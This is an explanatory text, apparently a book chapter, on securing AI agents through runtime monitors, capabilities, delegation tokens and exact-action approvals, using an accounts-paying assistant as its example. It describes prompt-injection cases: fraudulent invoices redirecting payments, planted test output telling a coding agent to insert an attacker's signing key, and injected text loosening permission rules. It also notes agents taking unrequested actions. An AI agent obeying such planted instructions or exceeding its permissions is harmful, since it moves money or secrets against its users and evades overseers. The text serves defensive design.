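*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves a limit on which rules such a monitor can enforce by halting the agent. The monitor has access only to what the agent has done so far and what it is about to do. Halting can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing the agent does afterwards could put it right. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. The table applies this result to the accounts assistant.

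| Rule | Can halting enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than $500 in one order | Yes | The order that breaks the rule is a definite step |
| Never send a message after reading the salary file | Yes | The first message after the reading breaks the rule |
| Pay every valid invoice eventually | No | However late it is, the assistant could still pay |
| Pay every valid invoice within 30 days | No | Stopping the assistant doesn't stop the clock |
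| Never reveal anything about salaries | Not exactly | It depends on what the assistant would have sent if the salaries had been different |

To enforce the message rule, the monitor only needs to track whether the assistant has read the salary file. It starts in a state called "file not read", which allows any step. When the assistant reads the salary file, the monitor moves to "file read", which allows anything except a message. If the assistant then tries to send one, the monitor halts it.

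The same rule can replace the last one in the table. An assistant that sends nothing after reading the file can't reveal salaries in a later message, but the rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as sending a supplier a harmless reminder.

A rule can also fail because normal work briefly breaks it. Suppose the company requires the ledger to match the bank account at every step. The assistant can't make a payment and record it at the same moment, so the two will briefly differ whichever it does first. A strict monitor would have to block every payment. If the company only needs the two to match at the end of the day, it can more easily check them then. A monitor that can also add steps, such as writing the missing ledger entry, could enforce some rules that it couldn't enforce just by halting the assistant.

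An agent can have several monitors, each with its own rule, and may take a step only if all of them allow it. The finance department can then write the payment limits and the security team can write the rules about data, without either having to understand the other's.

### One rule for the accounts assistant

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. One of their examples requires confirmation before an agent sends money to anyone outside the user's family. An equivalent for the accounts assistant could look like this:

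```
rule @inspect_payment
trigger PayInvoice
check !account_on_supplier_list
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose an invoice from the paper supplier contains a fraudster's account number, and the assistant believes it:

1. The model proposes a payment of $480 to the fraudster's account.
2. AgentSpec intercepts the proposal before the harness carries it out, because PayInvoice triggers the rule.
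3. A short program, which someone at the company has written, looks up the paper supplier in the company's list and compares the account numbers. They differ, so the condition holds.
4. AgentSpec pauses the assistant and asks the finance manager. If the manager refuses, the assistant stops without paying.

Checking names, hashes and signatures doesn't detect this invoice, because the invoice changes nothing in the assistant. The rule catches it without requiring a judgement about whether it looks genuine, and still works if the provider has replaced the model.

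Small mistakes in a rule can make it useless. When an AgentSpec rule lists several conditions, it applies only if all of them hold. If someone added the $500 limit to the rule above as a second condition, "amount over $500", the rule would require confirmation only for payments over $500 to unknown accounts, and the $480 payment would go through. The company needs two separate rules, one for unknown accounts and one for amounts over $500.

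The company also needs to decide what the limit covers. If it applies to each payment separately, the assistant can pay a $900 invoice in two halves. AgentSpec's conditions can take the agent's earlier steps into account, so a better rule would add up all payments for the same invoice, but whoever writes the rules has to anticipate split payments.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on several agents, including a coding agent and a simulated household robot. The rules caught over 90% of the coding agent's unsafe actions. They stopped every hazardous task that the robot had completed without them, and its success on safe tasks fell only from about 59% to 54%. Each check took a few milliseconds. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, and a company won't have such a complete list.

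OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, also wrote rules. They caught 87% of the risky code in new cases, but some were too narrow, such as a rule about deleting important files that covered only the files in its examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against dangerous pouring that also stopped a robot from watering a plant. Newer models would probably write better rules, but people would still need to review them.

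### Rules that change during a task

Fixed rules work well for paying invoices because the task is much the same every time, but the tools a general assistant needs may not be clear until it has started a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model write rules for each task and revise them as the task proceeds.

Progent's rules allow or forbid particular tools with particular inputs, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. When the model proposes new rules, a solver (a program that settles logical questions automatically) searches for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. If there is no such call, the new rules are at least as strict, and Progent adopts them immediately. If there is one, the change needs approval. In symbols, where A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, Progent accepts new rules P′ automatically only if:

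A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

For example, the accounts assistant might start a task with permission to pay any listed supplier up to $500. After it opens the paper supplier's invoice, the model proposes to allow only a payment of $480 to that supplier's listed account. This rule is stricter, so it takes effect at once. If the invoice tricks the model into proposing the fraudster's account instead, the solver finds a payment that the old rules would have blocked, and Progent asks for approval. The solver's answer is a small proof, which is feasible because it concerns the rules and not the model.

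On AgentDojo, a test suite in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and files, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial rules, which the model writes from the user's request before it reads anything an attacker could have touched, cut the share to 2.5% on their own. Only 6% of updates to the rules needed approval, so the system shouldn't tire people with constant questions.

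The approval step is also the weak point. The solver can establish that a change adds permissions but not whether the user's task requires them, so the step gives little protection to a person who approves everything. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules, and that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies. Automatic tightening is also a risk, because a malicious invoice could lead the model to remove an honest supplier from the rules. This wouldn't lose any money, but it would stop a legitimate payment.

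### Mistakes within the rules

A monitor can't stop the assistant from making a bad choice that the rules allow. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into preferring the attacker's product when several would be acceptable. For the accounts assistant, the equivalent is a $480 invoice from a listed supplier for paper that never arrived. The amount and the account are correct, so the rules allow the payment, and only the assistant's judgement could prevent it.

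Tests estimate how often that judgement fails, while the rules limit the loss from each failure. If the assistant passed 300 clean runs and the limit is $500, the company could expect to lose at most about $5,000 on the next 1,000 similar invoices (10 failures at $500 each). If the invoices don't resemble those in the test, the limit per invoice still holds, but the possible total loss rises to $500,000. A monthly cap, which a monitor can also enforce, would be a sensible addition.

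If the company blocks a supplier over the weekend, the monitor can catch the queued payment only by checking the supplier list again when the payment leaves the queue. An altered payment tool is harder to catch, because a monitor that checks the assistant's requests to the tool doesn't check what the tool does with the invoice.

Schneider also points out that a monitor works only if it observes every relevant step, can stop the agent, and is out of the agent's reach. There may be many ways to send a message, some obscure, and a rule about messages has to cover them all. The same is true of payments. If the assistant also has a browser logged in to the bank, it can pay a supplier through the bank's website without calling the payment tool, and the rule about supplier accounts won't run.

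## Capabilities that carry their own permission

The company could close off side routes, such as the bank's website, by giving the accounts assistant no bank login. Instead, the company would give the assistant a capability for each thing it may do, such as a reference it can use to pay the paper supplier, and no other way to reach the bank.

A capability is a reference that specifies what its holder may do, whereas names, hashes, signatures and test results mostly help to specify who may act. Because the permission attaches to the reference, a payment service, for example, doesn't have to check which agent is using the capability.

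### Access lists and ambient authority

Most computers keep a list, for each file or account, of the people who may use it. When a program makes a request, the system looks up the program's user on that list, much as a doorman at a concert checks names on a guest list. A capability is more like a ticket, because the doorman checks the ticket and not the name. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommends this approach for agents, with systems asking for proof that a request is authorized rather than proof of who is making it.

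A capability has to be hard to forge. An operating system can keep the real references in a protected table and give each program only the numbers of its own entries, so making up a number gives the program no additional access. Some programming languages offer no way to turn text into a reference. Across a network, a capability is usually a long random string or a signed token, which nobody can realistically guess.

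With access lists, a program usually runs with all of its user's permissions, which security researchers call ambient authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) explains that a program with ambient authority only has to name a resource to act on it. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account can delete any file the developer can, even if the file has nothing to do with its task.

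Textbooks often present access lists and capabilities as two ways of storing the same table:

| | Company bank account | Salary file |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts assistant | pay | no access |
| Payroll assistant | pay | read |

Access lists and capabilities differ in how a program indicates which resource it wants and in how permissions pass from one program to another. Both differences are missing from a table of who can do what at one moment, where each column is an access list for one resource and each row is one agent's set of capabilities. "Capability Myths Demolished", a 2003 paper by Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro, uses the term "equivalence myth" for the belief that the two systems are therefore equivalent. In an access-list system, the program supplies a name, and the system looks for a matching permission separately. With a capability, the program can't indicate the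 resource without also presenting the right to use it.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described how this difference caused damage at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The program at fault was a compiler, which turns code into a program that a computer can run.

1. The operators let the compiler write to any file in a system directory called SYSX, because it kept usage statistics there.
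2. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. Ordinary users had no right to change it.
3. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging information.
4. A user gave it the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler requested permission to write to that file. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, which covered everything in SYSX, and agreed.
6. The debugging information overwrote the billing records.

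Every check worked as designed. The compiler was a deputy for both the operators and the user, and it used the operators' authority on a file the user had chosen. It had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use.

The programmers could have made the compiler check each file name against the user's rights. But then every program that serves several users would need its own copy of the system's access rules, and a mistake in any copy would bring the problem back.

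With capabilities, the user opens a debugging file and passes the compiler a reference that includes the right to write to it. The operators give the compiler a separate reference to the statistics file. When the compiler writes debugging information, it uses the user's reference. The user has no reference that permits writing to the billing file, so they can't pass one to the compiler. They could pass the name BILL, but the compiler can't turn a name into access.

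This protection disappears if one capability covers many resources. Bucci and colleagues point out that someone with permission to query several databases still has to name the one to query, so the name and the permission are separate again. They recommend that the holder first create a narrower capability for that database and use it instead.

### A misleading invoice

An agent that reads a fraudulent invoice can make the compiler's mistake by using the authority of the company's bank login to pay the account listed on the invoice. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes the same pattern in browser agents that follow a web page's instructions to give outside applications access to a user's account: "The session supplies authority, and the page supplies designation."

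The company needs a separate capability for each approved supplier, with the supplier's bank account fixed inside it. A single capability called "pay from the company account" wouldn't help much, because the assistant would still have to supply an account number as text. With separate capabilities, even an assistant that accepts the fraudster's invoice as genuine has no capability that sends money to the fraudster's account. If it uses the paper supplier's capability, the money goes to the paper supplier.

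In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) similarly argue that only a user's request, and not the text of a document, should have the authority to choose a destination or widen access, even though both reach the model as words.

This approach makes the assistant less flexible. When a genuine new supplier sends an invoice, the assistant can't pay it until somebody creates a capability for that supplier. This is probably acceptable for payments, since companies already check new suppliers' bank details. It would be more inconvenient in an assistant that answers email from strangers.

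### Obtaining and narrowing a capability

In an object-capability system, the strictest kind, a program can obtain a reference in only four ways:

- It has the reference when the system starts.
- It creates something new and receives the only reference to it.
- Whoever creates the program gives it the reference at that moment.
- Another program that holds the reference sends it, which requires a connection between the two.

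These rules let a designer work out in advance everything an agent could reach. If the accounts assistant has no reference to the salary file and no connection to anything that has one, nothing written in an invoice can make it read the file.

A holder can also pass on a weaker version of a capability, which is called attenuation. For example, the assistant could give a subagent a reference that pays only the paper supplier, only up to $500, and only until Friday. Agents don't always limit what they pass on. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that in OpenAI's Codex, a subagent holds as much authority as the agent that started it.

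Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, expresses the rule with sets. If K₀ is the set of things the finance manager may do, K₁ the set passed to the assistant and K₂ the set passed to the subagent, each set must be contained in the one before. The subagent's real authority is whatever appears in all of them and hasn't expired:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂

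Tallam argues that this rules out the confused deputy, because a deputy can't exceed the authority of the parties it acts for. That is true of everyone in the chain, but the person who wrote the fraudulent invoice isn't in it. If all three sets include "pay any account", their intersection does too, so the agent is still permitted to pay the invoice. Attenuation helps against a misleading document only if someone has already narrowed the capability enough.

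Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let a holder narrow a capability without contacting the service that issued it. They use HMAC, a hash that only someone with the right secret key can compute. Suppose the payment service has a secret key k. It makes a macaroon for the assistant, with one condition:

```
s0 = HMAC(k, macaroon's identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount at most $500")
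```

The service gives the assistant the identifier, the condition and s1, but not s0. To narrow the macaroon for a subagent, the assistant uses s1 as the key for another condition:

```
s2 = HMAC(s1, "pay only the paper supplier")
```

The subagent receives the identifier, both conditions and s2. When it presents them, the service recomputes each step from k and checks that the result is s2 and that the payment meets both conditions. To remove the second condition, the subagent would need s1, and nobody knows a practical way to compute s1 from s2.

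*CAPMAS* (2026) uses this kind of token for groups of agents. To decide how much the first token should allow, it searches for the services that match the user's request. The paper compares this search with having a language model choose from descriptions of all the services, but with 3,176 services the descriptions no longer fit in the model's input.

### AIP and tokens that only narrow

Macaroons have a drawback when several organizations are involved. A service needs the secret key to check one, and anyone with the key can also forge one. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, short for Agent Identity Protocol, uses signatures instead, so that a service needs only public keys. For the accounts assistant, a token could develop like this:

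1. The company's system signs a first block. It allows payments and email, sets a budget of $500, limits how many times agents may delegate, and expires in 30 minutes.
2. The assistant adds a block that names a subagent, allows only payments, lowers the budget to $480 and states the reason. It signs this block with its own key.
3. The subagent sends the token with its payment request. The payment server checks every signature and confirms that the request is within the limits of every block.

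A subagent can't gain email access by adding a block that allows it, because the server rejects any block that allows more than the previous one. The receiving server enforces this rule, so the scheme protects only servers that adopt it. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found none that required authentication.

Prakash tried six kinds of attack, such as using a tool outside the token's scope or presenting an expired token, 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, but not delegation beyond the permitted depth or delegation without a stated reason. Repeating the same attack adds little information, so this is closer to six tests than 600. An agent can also pass the check for a stated reason by writing any reason. AIP added about 0.22 milliseconds to a tool call on one machine, which is negligible next to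 the seconds a model takes to respond.

The AIP token sets a spending limit, but AIP doesn't add up what the agent has spent, so the subagent could present the same token for two payments of $480. The payment service would have to keep the total itself.

### Withdrawing a capability

An owner can take a capability back after handing it over. The usual method is to give the recipient a reference to a small forwarding program, which passes requests on to the real resource until the owner switches it off. If the owner makes a separate forwarder for each recipient, the owner can cut off one recipient without affecting the others. Critics used to argue that capabilities could not be revoked, and "Capability Myths Demolished", by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, lists this claim as a myth.

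When a company blocks a supplier on Saturday, it can switch off that supplier's capability, so a payment queued on Friday fails on Monday because its reference no longer works. This requires the payment service to use the reference when the money leaves. If the service already used it on Friday and queued a plain bank order, switching off the capability won't stop the payment.

Withdrawing a delegation is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose the accounts assistant and a purchasing assistant both delegate to the same document reader, which uses a translation agent. If the accounts department withdraws its delegation, a system that cancels everything further down the chain would disable both helpers, even though the purchasing assistant still needs them.

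Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, therefore bind a withdrawal to one link between two agents. If G is the network of delegations and e is the withdrawn link, the agents that should lose authority are:

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here "reach" means all the agents connected to an original source of authority, and the backslash means "except". In the example, the reader and the translator are still connected through the purchasing assistant, so neither loses authority. Each delegation and withdrawal is signed, so a service can check the result without asking a central authority.

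Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. They then replayed withdrawals on the recorded delegations. VERA kept a shared agent's authority in all 320 cases where the agent still had another valid delegation, while cancelling everything down the chain removed it every time. Cancelling only within one organization missed agents elsewhere in all 880 cases where some of them should have lost authority.

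VERA's own definition determines the right answers here, so the perfect score shows only that the program follows that definition. A company that requires two departments to approve a helper would need a different rule, because the helper should stop as soon as either department withdraws its approval.

The study also found that if both departments withdraw at once and the system handles the requests separately, the reader keeps its access, because each calculation treats the other department's link as intact. In random networks, handling simultaneous withdrawals one by one missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

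VERA doesn't notify services of withdrawals, so a service that hasn't learned of one will continue to accept the old delegation. *Overlaying Governance* stores delegations in a central graph, which makes withdrawal simpler because an administrator only deletes a link, but every check depends on reaching the central system. AIP mostly relies on tokens that expire within an hour, which is a long time for a payment agent.

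### Keeping permissions away from the model

A language model produces text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference the way an ordinary program can. If the harness puts a secret token in the model's input, a malicious document might cause the model to reveal it. Designers usually keep the capabilities in the harness and let the model refer to resources by name.

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope for coding agents. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call reads the user's request and the list of file names, and proposes which files and commands the task will need. The harness checks the proposal and fixes it as the limit on permissions for the whole task, whereas Progent keeps revising its rules. Each subagent gets its own smaller set of permissions within that limit, and the harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

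In the researchers' example, a developer asks an agent to fix some failing tests. One subagent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted a message in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and that the agent should put a new one, which the attacker controls, in the source code. A single policy for the whole task would allow this change, because the file is ordinary and the fix requires editing source code. CapScope blocks it because the subagent that reads the test output can't edit anything.

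The researchers tested this with five small repair tasks and five places for hidden instructions, running each combination three times.

| Permissions | Runs where the planted action happened, out of 75 | Successful repairs, out of 75 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the user's permissions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
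| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list gave almost no protection because the planted actions looked like normal work. The drop from 33 successful attacks to 3 is the best evidence here for giving each agent its own permissions. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the CapScope runs, so the improvement came from blocking the action rather than from making the model more sceptical. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that agents load automatically. Such attacks can succeed when permissions are too wide or when planted text influences which permissions a subagent receives.

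CapScope took more than twice as long as unrestricted agents, partly because blocked agents kept trying. Two of its seven failed repairs failed because the initial ceiling left out a permission they needed. The tests used one fairly small model, and larger projects might need many more permissions that nobody can predict from file names.

The accounts assistant could use the same division. One subagent would read invoices but have no power to pay, and a second would make payments without seeing the invoices. The second would still need to know which supplier to pay and how much, so a false amount on an invoice could reach it through the first subagent's report.

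Bouras and colleagues describe CapScope as a monitor that checks named resources, not as a true object-capability system. The model still supplies file names as text, and the harness matches them with permissions. The confused deputy problem therefore remains within one subagent's permissions.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), controls how data moves between steps. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads documents but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may receive it. The researchers call these labels capabilities, although they attach to data rather than resources.

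To pay an invoice, the program might extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in the company's list, and send the payment. The invoice can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never read it. If the program took the account number from the invoice instead, the number's label would record that source, and the interpreter could refuse the payment under a rule that accounts must come from the list. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Someone still has to write the rules, and the design is poorly suited to tasks that depend on instructions inside a document, such as "do what this email asks".

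*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a design closer to object capabilities. The agent writes programs in Scala, whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code uses. For example, a function that fetches unread emails marks them as classified, and the compiler can reject code that would leak classified data.

### Approval by kind of power

Capabilities also offer a better way to decide when an agent should ask for approval. Many systems attach approval to tools, requiring it for "send email" but not for "create calendar event", even though a calendar invitation to an outsider can contain the same confidential figures as an email.

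Tallam's design attaches approval to the capability an action needs. Emailing an outsider and inviting one to a meeting both need a capability called "transmit-external", and any action that needs it requires the user's approval. The same rule would cover a new file-sharing tool immediately, as long as someone had labelled the tool correctly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) makes a similar case for sorting tools by whether they only calculate, read, write or destroy. A rule about destructive actions then applies to both a calendar and a shop.

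Chen and colleagues provide evidence that restricting a single tool can achieve very little. They listed 599 outcomes that a company might care about, such as deleting a file outside the project, and worked out which ones three coding agents could bring about in each of their modes. OpenCode's planning mode restricts its built-in file editor, but the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode because it kept access to the command line. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, and the number of outcomes it could bring about fell from 552 to 76.

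However, the labels have to be right. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label 100 unfamiliar tools from their descriptions. The model chose the same main action as human reviewers for 90% of the tools, but the same full set of action labels for only 69%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so agreement would probably be higher for a typical collection. But the labels rely on the provider's description, which a dishonest provider can write to make a tool look harmless.

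Yan also tested whether such rules protect people. In the study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually. Another set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the request, by about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

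The participants' choices explain much of this. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The study doesn't establish why people with rules approved more of these actions than people without them, because the groups' screens differed in several ways.

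These results cast doubt on Tallam's choice to ask the user about every external transmission, but not on grouping actions by power. The company could allow transmissions to listed suppliers, forbid them to everyone else, and ask the user only about the few borderline cases.

### Objections and replies

Some critics worry that capabilities can leak, as OAuth tokens can. Bucci and colleagues take this seriously and write that nobody knows whether agents can keep secrets. One of their proposals is a separate, non-AI program that holds all the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf.

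A related worry is that an agent may deliberately pass a capability to someone who shouldn't have it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro replied that in an object-capability system the agent can do this only if it also has a connection to the recipient. That is a good answer for a subagent that can talk only to the payment service, but not for an agent with open internet access.

Forbidding agents to pass on their permissions may make matters worse. Bucci and colleagues argue that a holder who needs help will then share a password or forward the helper's requests as their own. Either way, the log shows the wrong party, and a shared password usually gives the helper more than it needed.

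A system that doesn't check who holds a reference can still record who acted if each recipient gets a separate capability. The log can then show which capability an agent used and who issued it, which it couldn't do if everyone used copies of one token. Access lists can make it harder to tell who is responsible. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, Bob asks Alice to give Carol access to a file. The log shows that Alice changed the list but not that Bob asked, so if Carol misuses the file, Alice may not know whom to hold responsible. If Alice instead delegates access to Bob, and Bob delegates it to Carol, Alice holds Bob responsible and Bob holds Carol responsible.

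The chain has to end with someone who can bear responsibility. An agent that exists for ten seconds can't bear it, so the company still needs identity records that link each agent to a person or organization.

Like a monitor's rules, capabilities can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it properly holds, for example by paying a listed supplier for paper that never arrived. Bouras and colleagues accept this limit, as does Prakash. Capabilities also don't detect changes to the things they refer to, so a capability for the payment tool still works after the operator alters the tool.

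A capability can also allow more than the approval behind it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. If the system turns that permission into a token that allows sending any mail, the mail service can check the token correctly and still deliver the wrong document to a stranger.

Finally, capabilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent with the right to read the salary file and the right to send email can leak everyone's pay. The company could give the two rights to separate agents that can't communicate, though some tasks need both. *AgentCap* (2026) and similar systems instead record what an agent has already used. In small controlled scenarios, *AgentCap* blocked both forbidden combinations its developers tried and all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

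Such a record has to cover data as well as actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) traces which sources went into a document, so that a rule such as "summary totals only" applies to what the agent is about to send, whoever the recipient is. Agents that share a limit also need a common record. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent reserve part of the total before each purchase, checking the limit and reserving the money in one indivisible step so that two agents can't both claim the last $500. A token that each agent checks separately can't enforce a shared limit, because it doesn't change when another agent spends the money.

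## One exact action

A capability to pay the paper supplier can release any number of payments. A much narrower permission covers one tool call with every input fixed, works once, and expires if unused. With it, the finance manager would approve one payment of $480 to one bank account, and the payment service wouldn't accept that approval for anything else.

The approval doesn't depend on how the agent works. Even if the provider replaces the model, the manager is still deciding about the same $480 payment. But the manager has to look at every payment, and the approval protects the company only if the manager sees the real payment and checks it carefully.

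### Linking a yes to an amount and a payee

European payment law already works this way for people. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), someone making an online payment usually must prove who they are in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and changing either makes it invalid. The regulation calls this dynamic linking.

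Suppose the finance manager approves a $480 payment to the paper supplier, and malware on the manager's computer then changes the account number on the order. The order no longer matches the code, so the bank refuses it. If the code had proved only that the manager was present, the bank would have sent the money. The regulation also requires banks to protect what the payer sees on the screen, because a payer who sees the wrong details can produce a valid code for the wrong payment.

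A payer can approve several payments at once, but the code must then be specific to the total and the payees. As written, the rule doesn't require the code to be specific to each payee's share. A code for $900 to two suppliers could still match after someone moved $300 from one supplier to the other. A company could close this gap by hashing the full list of payments.

The amount and payee cover most of what matters in a payment, but many other actions can't be summarized as briefly. An email has recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and changing any of them could do harm.

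### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which applies a similar idea to purchases by AI agents. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys, which is using it as a starting point for a standard.

In AP2, a mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorized. Suppose the accounts assistant orders $480 of paper from the supplier's online shop while the manager is available. According to the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

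1. The assistant fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout. It contains the products, quantity, amount, currency, payee and an identifier, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026).
2. The assistant sends the details to a trusted surface, which is a screen that ordinary code controls. The specification doesn't allow a language model to run it.
3. The manager reads the details and confirms. The trusted surface then signs two mandates on the manager's authority. The checkout mandate covers the purchase and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money.
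4. The company that holds the manager's card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment credential.
5. The shop receives the checkout mandate and the credential. It hashes the checkout that it sent and compares the result with the hash in the mandate. If they match, the payment can go ahead.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that both mandates contain the same hash of the checkout. If the assistant adds a printer after the manager has confirmed, the new checkout has a different hash and neither mandate covers it. Using two mandates also protects privacy, because the shop doesn't need the card details and the bank doesn't need the shopping list.

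AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The user signs an open mandate, which contains the conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase, and the shop and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the conditions. This is a standing approval with limits, because the user never sees the final purchase.

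The specification lets an agent present an open mandate again only after it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that relies on the agent to comply gives little protection. As with AIP's tokens, another party has to keep count of what the agent has spent.

Card companies may not know what the user approved. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and payment networks don't routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to access it.

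### Approving the $480 payment

The same approach can cover emails, file deletions and other actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

To test these conditions, they built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which sits between an agent and its tools on a machine that the agent can't reach. For the $480 invoice, it would work like this:

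1. The assistant sends the gateway a request to pay, with an explanation if it wants to add one.
2. The gateway puts the request in a standard form and computes its hash, h. The explanation isn't part of the standard form.
3. The gateway applies the company's policy, which can allow the payment, refuse it or require approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the payment and gives the assistant only a reference number.
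4. The manager opens a page from the gateway on their phone. Trusted code has written the text on the page from the stored payment, including the amount, the account and a warning if the company has never paid that account before. The assistant's explanation is in a closed box labelled as untrusted.
5. The manager approves with a fingerprint, and a private key on the phone signs a value, c, that depends on this payment and this request.
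6. The gateway verifies the signature. When the assistant returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and makes the stored payment.

The standard form might look like this:

```
tool: pay_invoice
effect: pay
account: paper supplier's account number
amount: 480.00
currency: USD
for: finance-manager
agent: accounts-assistant
session: 0001
expires: 15 minutes after issue
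```

The phone signs this value:

```
c = hash(label, h, approval number, random number, g)
```

Here g is the hash of any standing permission that the manager grants at the same time, and is empty if there isn't one.

Two programs could write the same payment with the fields in different orders, which would produce different hashes. The standard form removes such differences. The gateway also rejects unrecognized input and allows at most one amount per call, so the approver can't see one amount while the bank receives another.

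The gateway makes the payment it stored in step 3, so the assistant can't change the payment after the manager has approved it. If the assistant resends the inputs with any changes, the gateway refuses to pay.

If the invoice contains a fraudster's account number, the manager's phone shows that number with a warning that the account is new. The manager then has a good chance of catching the fraud, but the gateway can't determine which account is right. If a payment is still waiting at the gateway after the weekend, the approval has expired and the manager has to decide again. But if the company blocks the supplier five minutes after the approval, the signature is still valid.

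Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that ASU runs only what the approver agreed to. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the trusted text and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Nobody else can register a key in the approver's name.
- The page shows the same payment that it asks the phone to sign.

Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was removed. The third is necessary because the phone's security hardware signs a value without displaying the corresponding payment.

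### Missing properties in existing software

Many developers build agents with a runtime, a ready-made framework that can pause the agent and ask for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, running test programs on nine and examining the released code of the tenth. One of the nine had no approval feature, and some tests didn't apply to others.

| Property | Runtimes measured | Result |
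|---|---|---|
| Only the approved inputs can run | 8 | 3 passed, 1 passed partly, 4 failed |
| An approval works only once | 7 | 2 passed, 5 passed partly |
| The runtime limits how many requests an agent can make | 7 | None passed |

If an approval isn't tied to one exact action, the runtime may pause for approval of a $480 payment and then make a different one. In the four runtimes that failed, other software could change the inputs between the approval and the action, for example when it resumed the paused agent. The OpenAI Agents SDK was among those that passed, because it rejects a resumed run whose inputs have changed.

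The five runtimes that partially passed the single-use test have a subtler weakness. Each records in its saved state that the agent has used the approval. If someone restores an earlier copy of that state, for example after a crash, the record disappears and the action can run again. An approval with its own random number and expiry date could prevent this, as long as the list of used numbers is stored somewhere the restore doesn't affect.

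The researchers also concluded from the runtimes' documentation and code that none produces a signed approval an outsider could verify. A company that later disputed a payment would have only its own unsigned record of who approved it.

The audit covers what each runtime does by default, and a careful developer can fix several of these problems. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

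An approval can also fail if the wrong person can give it. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both times, the person who had requested the reset confirmed it in the same conversation, though they weren't the agent's owner. Asking again wouldn't have helped, because this person could also use every channel the agent had for reaching the owner.

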